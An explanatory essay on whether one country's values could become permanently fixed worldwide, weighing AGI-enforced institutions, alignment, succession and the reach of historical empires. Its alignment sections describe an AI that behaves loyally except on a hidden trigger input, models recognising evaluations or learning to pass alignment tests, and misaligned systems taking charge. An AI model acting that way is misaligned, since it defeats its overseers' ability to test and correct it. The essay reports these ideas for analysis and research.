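# Can a single nation's value lock-in spread to shape the whole long-term future?

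## What it would mean for one country's values to become permanent worldwide

Value lock-in is a hypothetical event after which those in power keep to a much smaller set of values than was possible before, and are very unlikely ever to leave it. Philosophers and AI researchers mostly discuss it at the scale of a whole civilisation, while politicians and strategists tend to ask whether one country, usually the United States or China, could fix its values at home, spread them to the rest of the world and keep them there. Kyrsten Sinema, a former US senator, urged her country to "make sure that American values are the values of the world". Drexel (2026) quotes her in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* and describes a common assumption in Washington, which he thinks is mistaken, that the values of whichever country wins the technical race will spread as a by-product.

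Most of this discussion relies on the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) requires only that AI can do most economically valuable work, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility of a well-educated adult. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some current models already qualify, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026).

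An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid growth in AI capabilities that begins when AI does AI research and each advance speeds up the next. Joe Carlsmith defines it roughly this way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), but adds that such feedback can also fade, so anyone who predicts an explosion needs to argue for it. The evaluation group METR, in its *Notes* for July 2026, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, but still treats self-sustaining acceleration as an open question.

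### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most careful definition of lock-in. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. Uncertainty here means that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather and the DNA of future people as chance, rather than any particular person's ignorance. On this definition, lock-in includes human extinction and a future in which independent groups of settlers scatter through space and permanently lose any ability to coordinate.

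Global value lock-in is the special case of lock-in that matters most here. It is a change from a world where powerful actors might end up with any of many different values to one where they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and where it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. A country that fixes its values at home has therefore not produced global lock-in if an equally strong rival remains free to adopt any values.

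Finnveden and colleagues define permanent lock-in as lasting until the civilisation ends, but they also count cases that last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that a power ruling Earth's civilisation would still meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so the question is not really about "forever". Even if he is right, a billion years is well over the length their definition requires.

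The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires specifying who is unable to make the change. For example, officials, human or artificial, might be designed to dislike a certain reform so that they would never pass it, even though they had the power to.

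The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He calls the definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman the best he knows, but still finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a trap, whereas in some central cases rulers could change course and don't. Defining lock-in as a state of society that persists doesn't help much either, because a loose standard of persistence includes too much and a strict one excludes a society that cycles forever between boom and bust. There is also no sharp line at which a drop in uncertainty becomes large enough to count.

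MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to occur, if its expected duration is a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. Path-dependence of this kind is a matter of degree and is easier to achieve than global value lock-in, so a country could have a lasting effect on the future without locking in anyone's values.

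### What can persist and what can spread

Talk of a country "lasting" conflates its regime, its institutions and its values. A regime is the ruler, dynasty or party that holds office. Institutions are the constitution, courts, markets or party structures through which people hold office, and they routinely outlive those people. Values are what the powerful are trying to bring about, and may include rules for their own revision, such as a commitment to accept whatever a free electorate decides. MacAskill thinks it matters much more whether values persist than whether any individual or regime does.

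Hanson observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last more or less indefinitely while their values change greatly, and he concludes that making an agent immortal does not make its values stable. A government's values can also outlast it if its successors continue to hold them.

"Spread" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean control, influence or resemblance. A state controls others when it can overrule them on what matters. It influences them when their governments still make their own decisions but decide differently because of its markets, technology or alliances. Other societies resemble it when they come to hold similar values or run similar institutions. This can happen without any control, and it counts as one country's values spreading only if that country contributed to it.

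*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies were within reach.

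A singleton is different from global value lock-in. A world republic whose citizens regularly vote in new aims might be a singleton, yet its values would remain open to change. Two blocs with fixed and opposed values, neither able to conquer the other, would amount to global value lock-in without a singleton. Bostrom extends the term "singleton" to cover a world in which all advanced cultures have independently come to accept the same fundamental values. Those cultures would share values without a common ruler, so this case needs to be kept separate from control when assessing one nation's legacy.

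Hanson similarly complains that MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world. In the other, decentralised competition gradually favours whichever values are fittest. The distinction matters because even if competition drastically narrowed the world's values, the surviving values might not be those of any present-day country.

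Drexel gives an example of a technology spreading without the values behind it. American engineers built the internet on libertarian principles, with open protocols and resistance to central control. China adopted it, built the Great Firewall around it and used it for surveillance and censorship. The United States had enormous influence over how people in China communicate, but this did very little to make China's values resemble its own.

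### A hegemon whose government changes

Suppose a country becomes a hegemon, meaning that no combination of other states can match its power, and takes control of the whole world. At the time, it is a one-party state. A hundred and fifty years later, its government changes completely, with new rulers, a new constitution and new official beliefs, but the country still governs the world from the same capital. Did the country's values become permanent worldwide?

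Control persisted, although the regime and its institutions did not. If rebels forced the change, the original order was never a singleton in Bostrom's full sense, because it could not stop an internal threat.

Suppose one party governs the world for a century and a half, and then a government with different values replaces it. Whether there was global value lock-in depends on which values the new government could have adopted, which an observer might not see. If it could have adopted practically any values, there was no lock-in, however tight the party's control had been. But if the party had arranged education, the army and the rules of succession so that only two or three ideologies ever had a chance of replacing its own, the range of possible values had narrowed long before the change. In that case, lock-in had occurred even though the party's own doctrine was gone.

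Persistent path-dependence is a weaker claim and may hold in both versions. In MacAskill's example, the United States or China becomes the hegemon after the creation of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that does what its makers intend. He allows that the winner's system of government might change dramatically, but thinks that which country wins could still affect how good the long-run future is likely to be. A sceptic will say that the difference disappears over enough centuries. MacAskill answers that most people who worry about AI systems seizing power already believe that a civilisation run by those systems would be worse in the long run than one run by humans. If they can judge that, he sees no strong reason why they could not also compare an American hegemon with a Chinese one. This reply works only if human-led futures differ enough to be worth comparing, which MacAskill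 believes but a sceptic could reject.

### Four premises

The full claim, that one country's values could become permanent worldwide, needs four things to be true.

- Entrenchment: the state fixes its regime or values at home for a very long time.
- Reach: that state gains control or influence over the rest of the world.
- Fidelity: what spreads is the state's values, and not only its tools, its wealth or the outward forms of its institutions.
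- Permanence: the worldwide result survives drift, schism, revolt and new rivals.

In the example above, the one-party state had reach and lacked permanence. The American internet in China had some reach and failed on fidelity.

Because the claim needs all four, their probabilities multiply. Take some invented numbers, chosen only to show the arithmetic. Let entrenchment have a probability of 0.5, reach 0.2, fidelity 0.5 and permanence 0.4. Then

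0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02,

or one chance in fifty. None of the four looks hopeless by itself, and the product is still small.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the premises before it. The 0.4 is the chance of permanence in a world where a state has already entrenched its values, gained worldwide reach and passed those values on intact. That world would be very different from ours, and whatever made the earlier steps possible would still be in effect.

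Forecasters find it hard to estimate the chance of passing a later stage given that the earlier ones have been passed. The entry *multiple stage fallacy* on the forum LessWrong gives a well-known example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets had Trump at 75%. A candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster supposed, and Silver should have allowed for that in his estimates for the later stages.

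AI could link reach and permanence in much the same way. MacAskill expects that in an intelligence explosion even a small lead could soon become decisive, and that a country which became hegemonic would probably try to lock in its position, for instance by having AGI enforce its constitution. Suppose the state has a 0.2 chance of getting a commanding AI lead, and that its chance of worldwide reach is 0.8 with the lead and 0.05 without it. Its overall chance of reach is then 0.2, the figure used above. Suppose also that a worldwide order has a 0.5 chance of lasting if it rests on such a lead, and no chance otherwise. Estimating permanence without considering reach gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. But the state has the lead in four-fifths of the cases where it gains reach, so the correct figure is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the lead makes no difference to entrenchment or fidelity, this mistake lowers the final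 estimate from the correct 0.02 to 0.005.

Even without AI, a state's values are more likely to last if it governs everyone, because it then faces none of the outside pressures that normally limit the damage when a single state goes wrong. Bostrom lists these pressures: competitors overtake the state, neighbours invade it, people emigrate, and more successful societies show its citizens an alternative.

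The dependence between reach and permanence can also lower the estimate. Hanson is sceptical of scenarios in which one AI system rapidly outgrows everyone else, and thinks nothing else MacAskill describes seems even remotely able to produce a lasting takeover. If he is right, both reach and permanence are less likely. Entrenchment might also limit reach, since a regime that keeps out foreign people, goods and ideas to protect its rule may lose some of the wealth and contacts it would need to gain influence abroad.

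Carlsmith, whose own argument about AI risk multiplies the probabilities of a chain of conditional premises, warns of two other distortions. People hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so adding premises tends to lower the result whatever the subject. Using only one or two premises tends to raise it, because that hides how many things have to go right. The order of the steps doesn't affect the product, even if a state gains control of the world before it settles its values, as long as each probability takes account of the steps before it.

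None of the four premises refers to dictatorship. Finnveden and colleagues write that an AGI-based institution could preserve a rule that civilisation's decisions be made democratically, and they imagine libertarians setting up very long-lasting constraints against interference with individual freedom. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have begun such a process. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years, and if the United States won the race to superintelligence and built those values into AGI-enforced institutions, the founders would have steered the long-term future in a direction they preferred.

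In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that markets and democracy should govern the far future, including a civilisation spread across a large part of space. They defend these institutions rather than a particular outcome, and value them partly because democracies correct their own errors. A world that could never abandon democracy would still count as global value lock-in, because it would have narrowed the values open to its powerful actors, but it would leave far more undecided than a world that could never abandon a particular creed. Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to change only through a few endorsed processes, such as voting or moral reflection. They add that building such an institution might require some of the same procedures as locking in something more specific.

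## Whether a state could fix its own values indefinitely

Many emperors and dictators, some with enormous power at home, have wanted to keep their societies exactly as they were. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives mostly mundane reasons why none of them succeeded. Rulers die, younger generations replace older ones, no government can watch everything its subjects do, and droughts or shortages disrupt the existing order. A state would have to overcome all of these obstacles to entrench its values.

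Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* makes the fullest case that AGI would let a state fix its values indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a determined institution run by AGI could competently pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to try. In their account, the institution must keep an exact record of its values, act on them faithfully, and prevent its own destruction.

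### Keeping an exact record

Constitutions and scriptures already preserve words quite well, but they lose their writers' judgement. Nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology, because they wrote down too little. An AGI could store far more information about how a state's founders think. It could spend years discussing borderline cases with them and later rule on new cases as they would have. Whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technique for running a copy of someone's brain on a computer, would preserve the founders themselves.

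Either kind of mind would be a digital file, and engineers can protect a file by storing several copies and trusting the majority. Suppose each copy has a 0.001 chance of corruption in any given period, the copies fail independently, and at the end of each period the institution compares them and repairs any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the record fails only if at least two go wrong in the same period. The chance of that is

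3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about three in a million. With five copies, at least three have to go wrong together, which has a probability of about

10 × 0.001³ × 0.999² ≈ 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million.

If each period is a year, an institution with three copies has a 95% chance of losing the record at least once in a million years. Five copies reduce that chance to about 1%, and seven to roughly one in 30,000. Repairs matter as much as the number of copies. If nobody checks the files for 1,000 periods, each has a 63% chance of being corrupted, and a majority vote is then more likely to be wrong than a single copy.

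These figures also depend on the copies failing independently. Suppose something ruins every copy at once, such as a bug in their shared software or an intruder with access to every site, and this happens on average once in 100,000 periods. The chance of losing the record is then at least one in 100,000 per period, however many copies there are. With five copies, that is a thousand times higher than calculated above, and the record will almost certainly not last a million periods.

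Finnveden and colleagues accept that it is fair to treat faults in different copies as independent only when they are small hardware faults. A meteor that hits a computer damages everything on it, so they would spread the copies around the world. This protects against local accidents, but if the founders trained the original badly, every copy has the same flaw and the majority vote will preserve it. Attackers can also deliberately target whatever the copies have in common. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could defend itself, since a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised.

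### Acting on the record

The institution also needs staff who will carry out its values. Human officials always have wishes of their own, such as survival or status. AGI systems could take over every job the institution depends on, provided the institution can align them (get them to pursue the goals it intends).

Alignment is an unsolved problem, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires only an easier version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant state could ban unaligned systems that would compete with its own, which would let it use alignment methods too slow and expensive for a company in a competitive market. The AGI's values also wouldn't have to match the ruler's exactly, since he might well prefer an AGI that mostly shares his values to an endless line of human heirs who would each change something.

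Even a well-aligned system's goals might drift. Error correction protects a file from accidental damage, but it doesn't prevent changes caused by learning. An AGI that runs a country has to keep learning, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be, new experience might shift them.

The proposed remedies rely on engineers being able to copy and rewind digital minds. The institution could often reset its systems to a state it has already tested. It could have copies that have learned little supervise copies that have learned a lot. Before a major decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently, and see whether they agree. Testing could still miss a disloyal system that behaves well except when it sees an input the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but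 extremely hard to find. The proposed response is to supervise the system whenever such an input appears and to inspect its internal computations.

They are less sure of this step than of the other two. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

### What ended regimes in the past

For the third step, the paper assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance and can make as many loyal AGI systems as it likes. Natural disasters would then be a minor threat. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption threatens civilisation mainly because dust would block the sun for years, and machines with nuclear power or stored energy could keep running through that. Political causes have ended far more regimes, and the paper discusses four of them.

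Ageing and death force every regime to hand over power, and each handover is a chance for change. AGI systems don't age, and medical progress might stop people from ageing too. It is unclear how much this would matter. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. These claims are compatible, because most dictators presumably lose power before old age can remove them, so a cure for ageing would add little to the average. But leaders as secure as Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their deaths made change possible.

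A revolt can succeed because the army and police join it or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to beat them. Loyal AGI soldiers and police would rule out the first kind. To prevent the second, the state could in principle assign an AGI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's, and "AGI and Lock-in" predicts that the price will fall and societies will become much richer. The paper suggests that much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the state could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a competing power or leaving for space without permission. MacAskill thinks a dictatorship might not need to watch its citizens at all, because most new minds would be designed, so the rulers could create a population that sincerely approves of them.

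Foreign conquest ended the Aztec empire and Hitler's Reich, but foreigners can also change a country without invading it. While isolated, Japan gave up guns almost completely, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. One proposed answer is that such pressures would disappear in a highly unified world. This is an assumption about world politics, and AGI would not itself remove these pressures on a state that still has powerful neighbours.

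New technologies can favour new values. Agriculture crowded people together and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. This source of change would end if society ever reached technological maturity, the point at which it has invented every major technology. Arguably, it could lose its force earlier. A new technology upsets an existing order when rival groups are evenly matched and the technology suits one group's values better. If one coalition is already far ahead and can make any number of loyal workers, a new technology is unlikely to give a weak group enough of an advantage to overtake it.

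According to the paper, the first and third steps are solid. For a single country, though, the third step is only as solid as the assumption that the country is dominant, and most countries never will be.

### A constitution that enforces itself

MacAskill describes how a state could combine the three steps. It would train an AGI to understand its constitution and want to enforce it. It would then either let that AGI run the country or build every military and police system to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear. The state would store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically load the original version to check that the working systems, which keep learning, still have the same goals. He compares this to having the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton interpret the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court. A country could set up this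 system within its borders without dominating anyone, but he thinks it would last indefinitely only if the country later became the hegemon or could keep a stable share of world power.

In another of his examples, Stalin manages in the 1950s to upload his mind or train an AGI that closely imitates him. He fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and without outside interference the regime could go on forever. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. This problem would be acute among copies of Stalin. Finnveden and colleagues expect purpose-built systems to give a designer more control than copied humans would. Hanson points out that an immortal agent can still change its mind. MacAskill answers that people may eventually be able to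 edit their own preferences, so a zealot could make his faith unshakeable.

A state would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Periods that start at ten years and keep doubling add up to more than a million years by the seventeenth. A government with a 95% chance of surviving each period would have a 42% chance of lasting that long. If it instead faced a constant 5% risk every decade, it would have less than a 1% chance of lasting even a thousand years. The argument therefore depends on the yearly risk falling by about half each period. A government that replaces its soldiers with loyal machines in the first decade could reasonably hope for that, but not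 if its rivals are improving their own weapons just as quickly.

MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have started such a process. If so, the point of no return can come long before the technology that completes the lock-in. It is also unclear exactly what the machines would preserve, because the founders' values have survived partly through later generations amending and reinterpreting them. The Constitution of 1787 protected slavery, and Madison owned slaves, so an AGI that applied the founders' own judgement would enforce something very different from what most Americans now mean by their constitution. An AGI that followed the constitution's later development would need a rule for deciding which future changes to accept.

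### Preserved values still need interpretation

Even a perfect record doesn't settle what to do in a world its writers never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues would have a stored mind decide, started afresh for each hard case so that nothing irrelevant has influenced it. But they admit that the mind has to learn about the changed world to judge a case in it, and that it isn't obvious which of the resulting changes in its opinions are drift and which are sensible responses to new facts.

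They suggest some warning signs. A less-informed copy might hear a fair summary of what a better-informed copy now wants and be confident that the better-informed copy has broken a rule nobody was supposed to break. Or the verdict might depend on the order in which the judges heard the arguments. These tests can detect a problem but not solve it. If the copies still disagree, the institution can choose an imperfect option that is clearly not disastrous. It can also train simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument so that nobody has to consider it again.

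In the extreme case, the institution could halt philosophy, and then technology, so that no unfamiliar dilemmas ever arose. The authors are especially confident that a civilisation willing to stagnate could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. This answers the objection, but only a state without serious rivals could safely do it. A country that stopped inventing things while its neighbours continued would eventually be too weak to resist them.

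The paper also mentions a possibility that would undermine its claim. If careful moral thinking tends to lead everyone to similar conclusions, an institution could keep some values only by refusing to think about them. The paper expresses the hope that few would make that choice.

### Alignment in late 2026

The second step assumes that somebody can align AGI and can tell that they have done so. AI companies now publish some evidence about how close they are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. It also lists ways this could be wrong. For instance, the models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and their tendencies might change suddenly as they get bigger. A commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised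 its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

In October, METR examined this part of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It considered the evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

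Limited capability is a good reason not to fear today's models, but it would not apply to an AGI that commanded an army. A state that wanted to lock in its values would need strong evidence that the AGI was loyal, and researchers don't yet know how to get it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught the models to do well on the tests. Evan Hubinger is more positive about the present in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic. He thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

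AI research is moving so fast that the state of alignment in 2026 is weak evidence about what a rich and patient government could achieve twenty years later. But the government might not have that long. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if AI becomes much more capable while alignment stays unsolved, misaligned systems will probably end up in charge. The result might still be permanent, but it would not preserve the values of the state that built them.

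### Successors and free neighbours

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asks whether the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let people resume fairly normal lives and began to move China towards a market economy.

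Caplan's explanation is a dilemma, set out in extracts that Econlib (2005) published while he was working on the chapter. A totalitarian state lasts only if each generation of leaders passes power to successors who still believe in the system. But as long as freer countries exist, the state has to keep up with them, which means exposing its future leaders to outside influences that weaken their faith. Soviet party members, for example, could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to keep up with.

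In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary*, one participant suggested that dictators' successors tend to be milder because a dictator eliminates everybody nearly as ruthless as he is. North Korea may be an exception because a ruling family can train its own heirs, although another participant doubted that heredity is a good way to select for effective brutality. The forum post *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* argues that the inherited preferences of any human elite would shift over thousands of generations, and that bad marriages and genetic chance usually ruin dynastic plans much sooner. It allows that AI rulers might be an exception.

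AI weakens Caplan's argument most where it concerns succession. A regime whose central decisions come from a stored and regularly checked AGI doesn't have to choose or educate an heir. Dictators also often have to promote loyal people over competent ones and then suffer from the resulting mistakes, a problem they could avoid by using an aligned AGI that is both loyal and competent.

AI could also help a closed state keep up with its rivals with less exposure to foreign ideas. The Soviet Union needed scientists, diplomats and managers who understood the West. If AI systems did most of that work, a similar regime could follow foreign science without sending its future leaders abroad. Its citizens might still compare their lives with those of people in freer countries, but their discontent would matter less to a government that no longer relied on them as soldiers or workers.

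AI does much less to protect a state from other countries. A free country can build AGI too, and if its systems are better, the closed country may have to change or may lose a war. Karnofsky also considers this the weakest part of his own case. He had argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years, but he later called his treatment of that idea "pretty hand-wavy". He writes that technology seems able to deal with death, disorder and natural disasters, but that there is no particular reason to expect it to stop governments from attacking one another.

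Karnofsky suggests several ways military competition might still end. The first country to automate science could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, the major powers could agree to divide up space, or space settlements could turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. Each of these would also answer Caplan's claim that lasting totalitarian rule needs a world without rivals, but a state cannot bring any of them about through domestic policy alone. Caplan's claim is therefore only partly weakened. AI might let a regime survive alongside free neighbours for much longer than the Soviet Union did, but it could survive indefinitely only if those neighbours were unable or unwilling to defeat it.

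### Whether a state would try

Past rulers have tried to eliminate competing values, and sometimes they succeeded. MacAskill cites Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. He adds that people with much better values could also feel pressure to lock them in, because leaving the future open means accepting some risk that fascists will one day control it. Finnveden and colleagues see a more selfish motive. If AGI compresses decades of technological and political upheaval into a few years, leaders may need unusually stable institutions just to stay in power, or stay alive, for a normal lifespan.

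Another argument is that even a small yearly chance of lock-in becomes close to a certainty over a long enough period, because an open society can close itself in any year and, once locked in, never reopens. This is persuasive about lock-in in general, as long as the yearly chance doesn't shrink towards zero. But it isn't a reason to expect the locked-in values to be those of any country that exists now. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change.

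### Published estimates

In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he described this as guesswork. The figure is unconditional, so it already accounts for the chance that no such government ever appears. It does not cover the lock-in of liberal values, and it would count a regime that collapsed after 1,100 years.

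The careers organisation 80,000 Hours cites this estimate in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism", which is a stronger claim than Caplan made. 80,000 Hours itself puts the risk of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on a calculation it describes as highly simplified.

Forethought's figures don't estimate the probability that lock-in will happen. Leaving aside alien civilisations, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society with AGI could remain stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust. That is the chance that such a society is possible, not that anyone will build it. MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This can't be read as a probability of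 lock-in, because a one-in-three chance of an event that removes all the variance would give the same figure as a certain event that removes a third of it.

None of these numbers can be used as the probability of entrenchment for a particular country. Caplan's 5% comes closest, but it is for a regime that is both entrenched and worldwide. He believes that free neighbours do much to bring down totalitarian states, so he would presumably give a regime with such neighbours a much smaller chance of lasting a thousand years.

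## How far single states and closed regimes have spread in the past

A regime could outlast every neighbour and still govern only its own territory. To make its values permanent worldwide, it would also need power beyond its borders, and no state has yet had enough to govern the whole world.

### The largest empires and blocs

In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), the political scientist Rein Taagepera measured the areas of states on historical maps covering 5,000 years and compared them with the Earth's 133 million square kilometres of dry land outside Antarctica. The Mongol Empire reached 24 million square kilometres in 1309, or 18% of that land. The British Empire reached 35.5 million in 1920, or 27%, which is still the record.

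Communist rule spread about as widely, but across many states. The CIA's *The Planetary Product in 1980*, which gives one analyst's estimates and not the agency's official view, lists sixteen communist countries that together had 34% of the world's people and 22% of its output. The history textbook *Ways of the World with Sources* puts the population share at almost a third in the 1970s.

| Power | Share of land | Share of world population |
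|---|---|---|
| Mongol Empire | 18% (1309) | about 31% (1290) |
| Qing China | 11% (1790) | about 37% (1800) |
| British Empire | 27% (1920) | 23% (1913) |
| Communist countries | 24% (Soviet Union and China alone) | 34% (1980) |

These shares overstate how much any one government controlled. The Mongol figure dates from the empire's last formal reunification, when its western and central parts had already governed themselves for about fifty years. The empire broke into four states in 1310, and the largest held less than half of the land. Much of the British total was Canadian tundra and Australian desert. Qing China had the highest share of population, but most of those people lived in lands that Chinese dynasties had governed for centuries.

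About two-thirds of the people under communist rule in 1980 lived in China, a bitter rival of the Soviet Union. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, had 8.4% of the world's population. Adding Cuba, Mongolia and the communist states of Indochina raises the share to only about 10%.

Figures for ancient empires are less reliable. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) points out that one such list includes a Median empire of 2.8 million square kilometres in about 585 BC, though that empire probably never existed.

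Taagepera also tracks how concentrated the world's land has become. His measure, the effective number of states, is

N = A² / (A₁² + A₂² + …),

where A is the total land area and A₁, A₂ and so on are the areas of the separate states. Ten equal states that cover all the land give N = 10. One state with half the land, surrounded by a great many tiny ones, gives N = 4. The number fell from perhaps a million before the first states formed to 9 at the peak of the British Empire. It then rose to 24 by 1995, as the European empires and the Soviet Union broke up.

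The exponential curve that best fits these numbers is N = 1300e^(−0.0019t), with t in years AD. It reaches 1, a single world state, in about the year 3800, and a similar curve for population reaches 1 in about 4300. Taagepera stresses that extrapolation is not prediction. He also notes that record-breaking empires often grew by claiming nearly empty land, and none remains outside Antarctica. A future record would have to come from conquest or from a merger of existing states. A state formed by merging many nations might not hold the values of any one of them.

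### Closed regimes

The share of people living in "closed autocracies" is no guide to how far closed regimes have spread, because the two terms mean different things. A closed regime keeps out foreign people, goods and ideas to protect its rule. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that rates how democratic countries are, defines a closed autocracy as a country whose chief executive faces no election, or none with real competition. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that 2.3 billion people, or 28% of humanity, lived in closed autocracies at the end of 2025. The analysis site Re: Russia puts the number of such countries at 35. One of them is Qatar, where most residents are foreigners, so a closed autocracy need not keep foreign people out. A democracy that sealed its borders to protect its constitution would be a closed regime without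 being a closed autocracy.

Tokugawa Japan is a standard example of a closed regime. In the 1630s its government banned Japanese people from travelling abroad, suppressed Christianity and expelled the Portuguese. It soon confined Dutch traders to a small island at Nagasaki, although trade with China and Korea continued. The policy protected the shoguns, Japan's military rulers, from foreign missionaries and from regional lords who might have used foreign trade to buy weapons. After closing the country, the shoguns did not try to build an overseas empire.

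Enver Hoxha, Albania's communist ruler from 1944 to 1985, broke with Yugoslavia in 1948, with the Soviet Union in 1961 and with China in 1978. His 1976 constitution banned foreign loans and investment. A CIA analyst joked that Albania judged all the other communist countries as if it were the only genuine one. A few small parties abroad took Albania as their model, but none came to power.

North Korea tried to expand by invading South Korea in 1950, and took most of the country before American-led forces drove it back. It later sponsored study groups abroad on Juche, its doctrine of self-reliance, but no government adopted it.

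The Soviet Union closed its society while spreading its system abroad. It censored foreign publications, controlled foreign trade and rarely let its citizens leave. From 1919 to 1943 it ran the Communist International (Comintern), an association of communist parties whose members had to accept decisions made in Moscow. After the Second World War, its army's presence helped it install similar, usually closed regimes across most of Eastern Europe. A summary of the World Bank's *World development report 1996* (Barr, Claessens and colleagues, 1996) describes the centrally planned countries as having seceded from the world market economy between 1917 and 1950.

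### Why expansion stopped

A state stops gaining from expansion when holding the next province takes more resources than the province yields. Distance makes a province harder to hold because orders and reports take time to travel. So the ruler has to give each governor soldiers, revenue and freedom to act, which the governor can use to become independent.

Taagepera attributes the sudden growth of empires around 600 BC to better ways of handling this problem. Persia built relay stations to speed up messages, and China later divided each province's authority among three officials who watched one another. More than two thousand years later, the telegraph helped hold much larger empires together. But technology is only part of the explanation. The Mongols ruled more than four times as much land as the Persians, although Taagepera considers the two empires' technology and organisation much the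 same.

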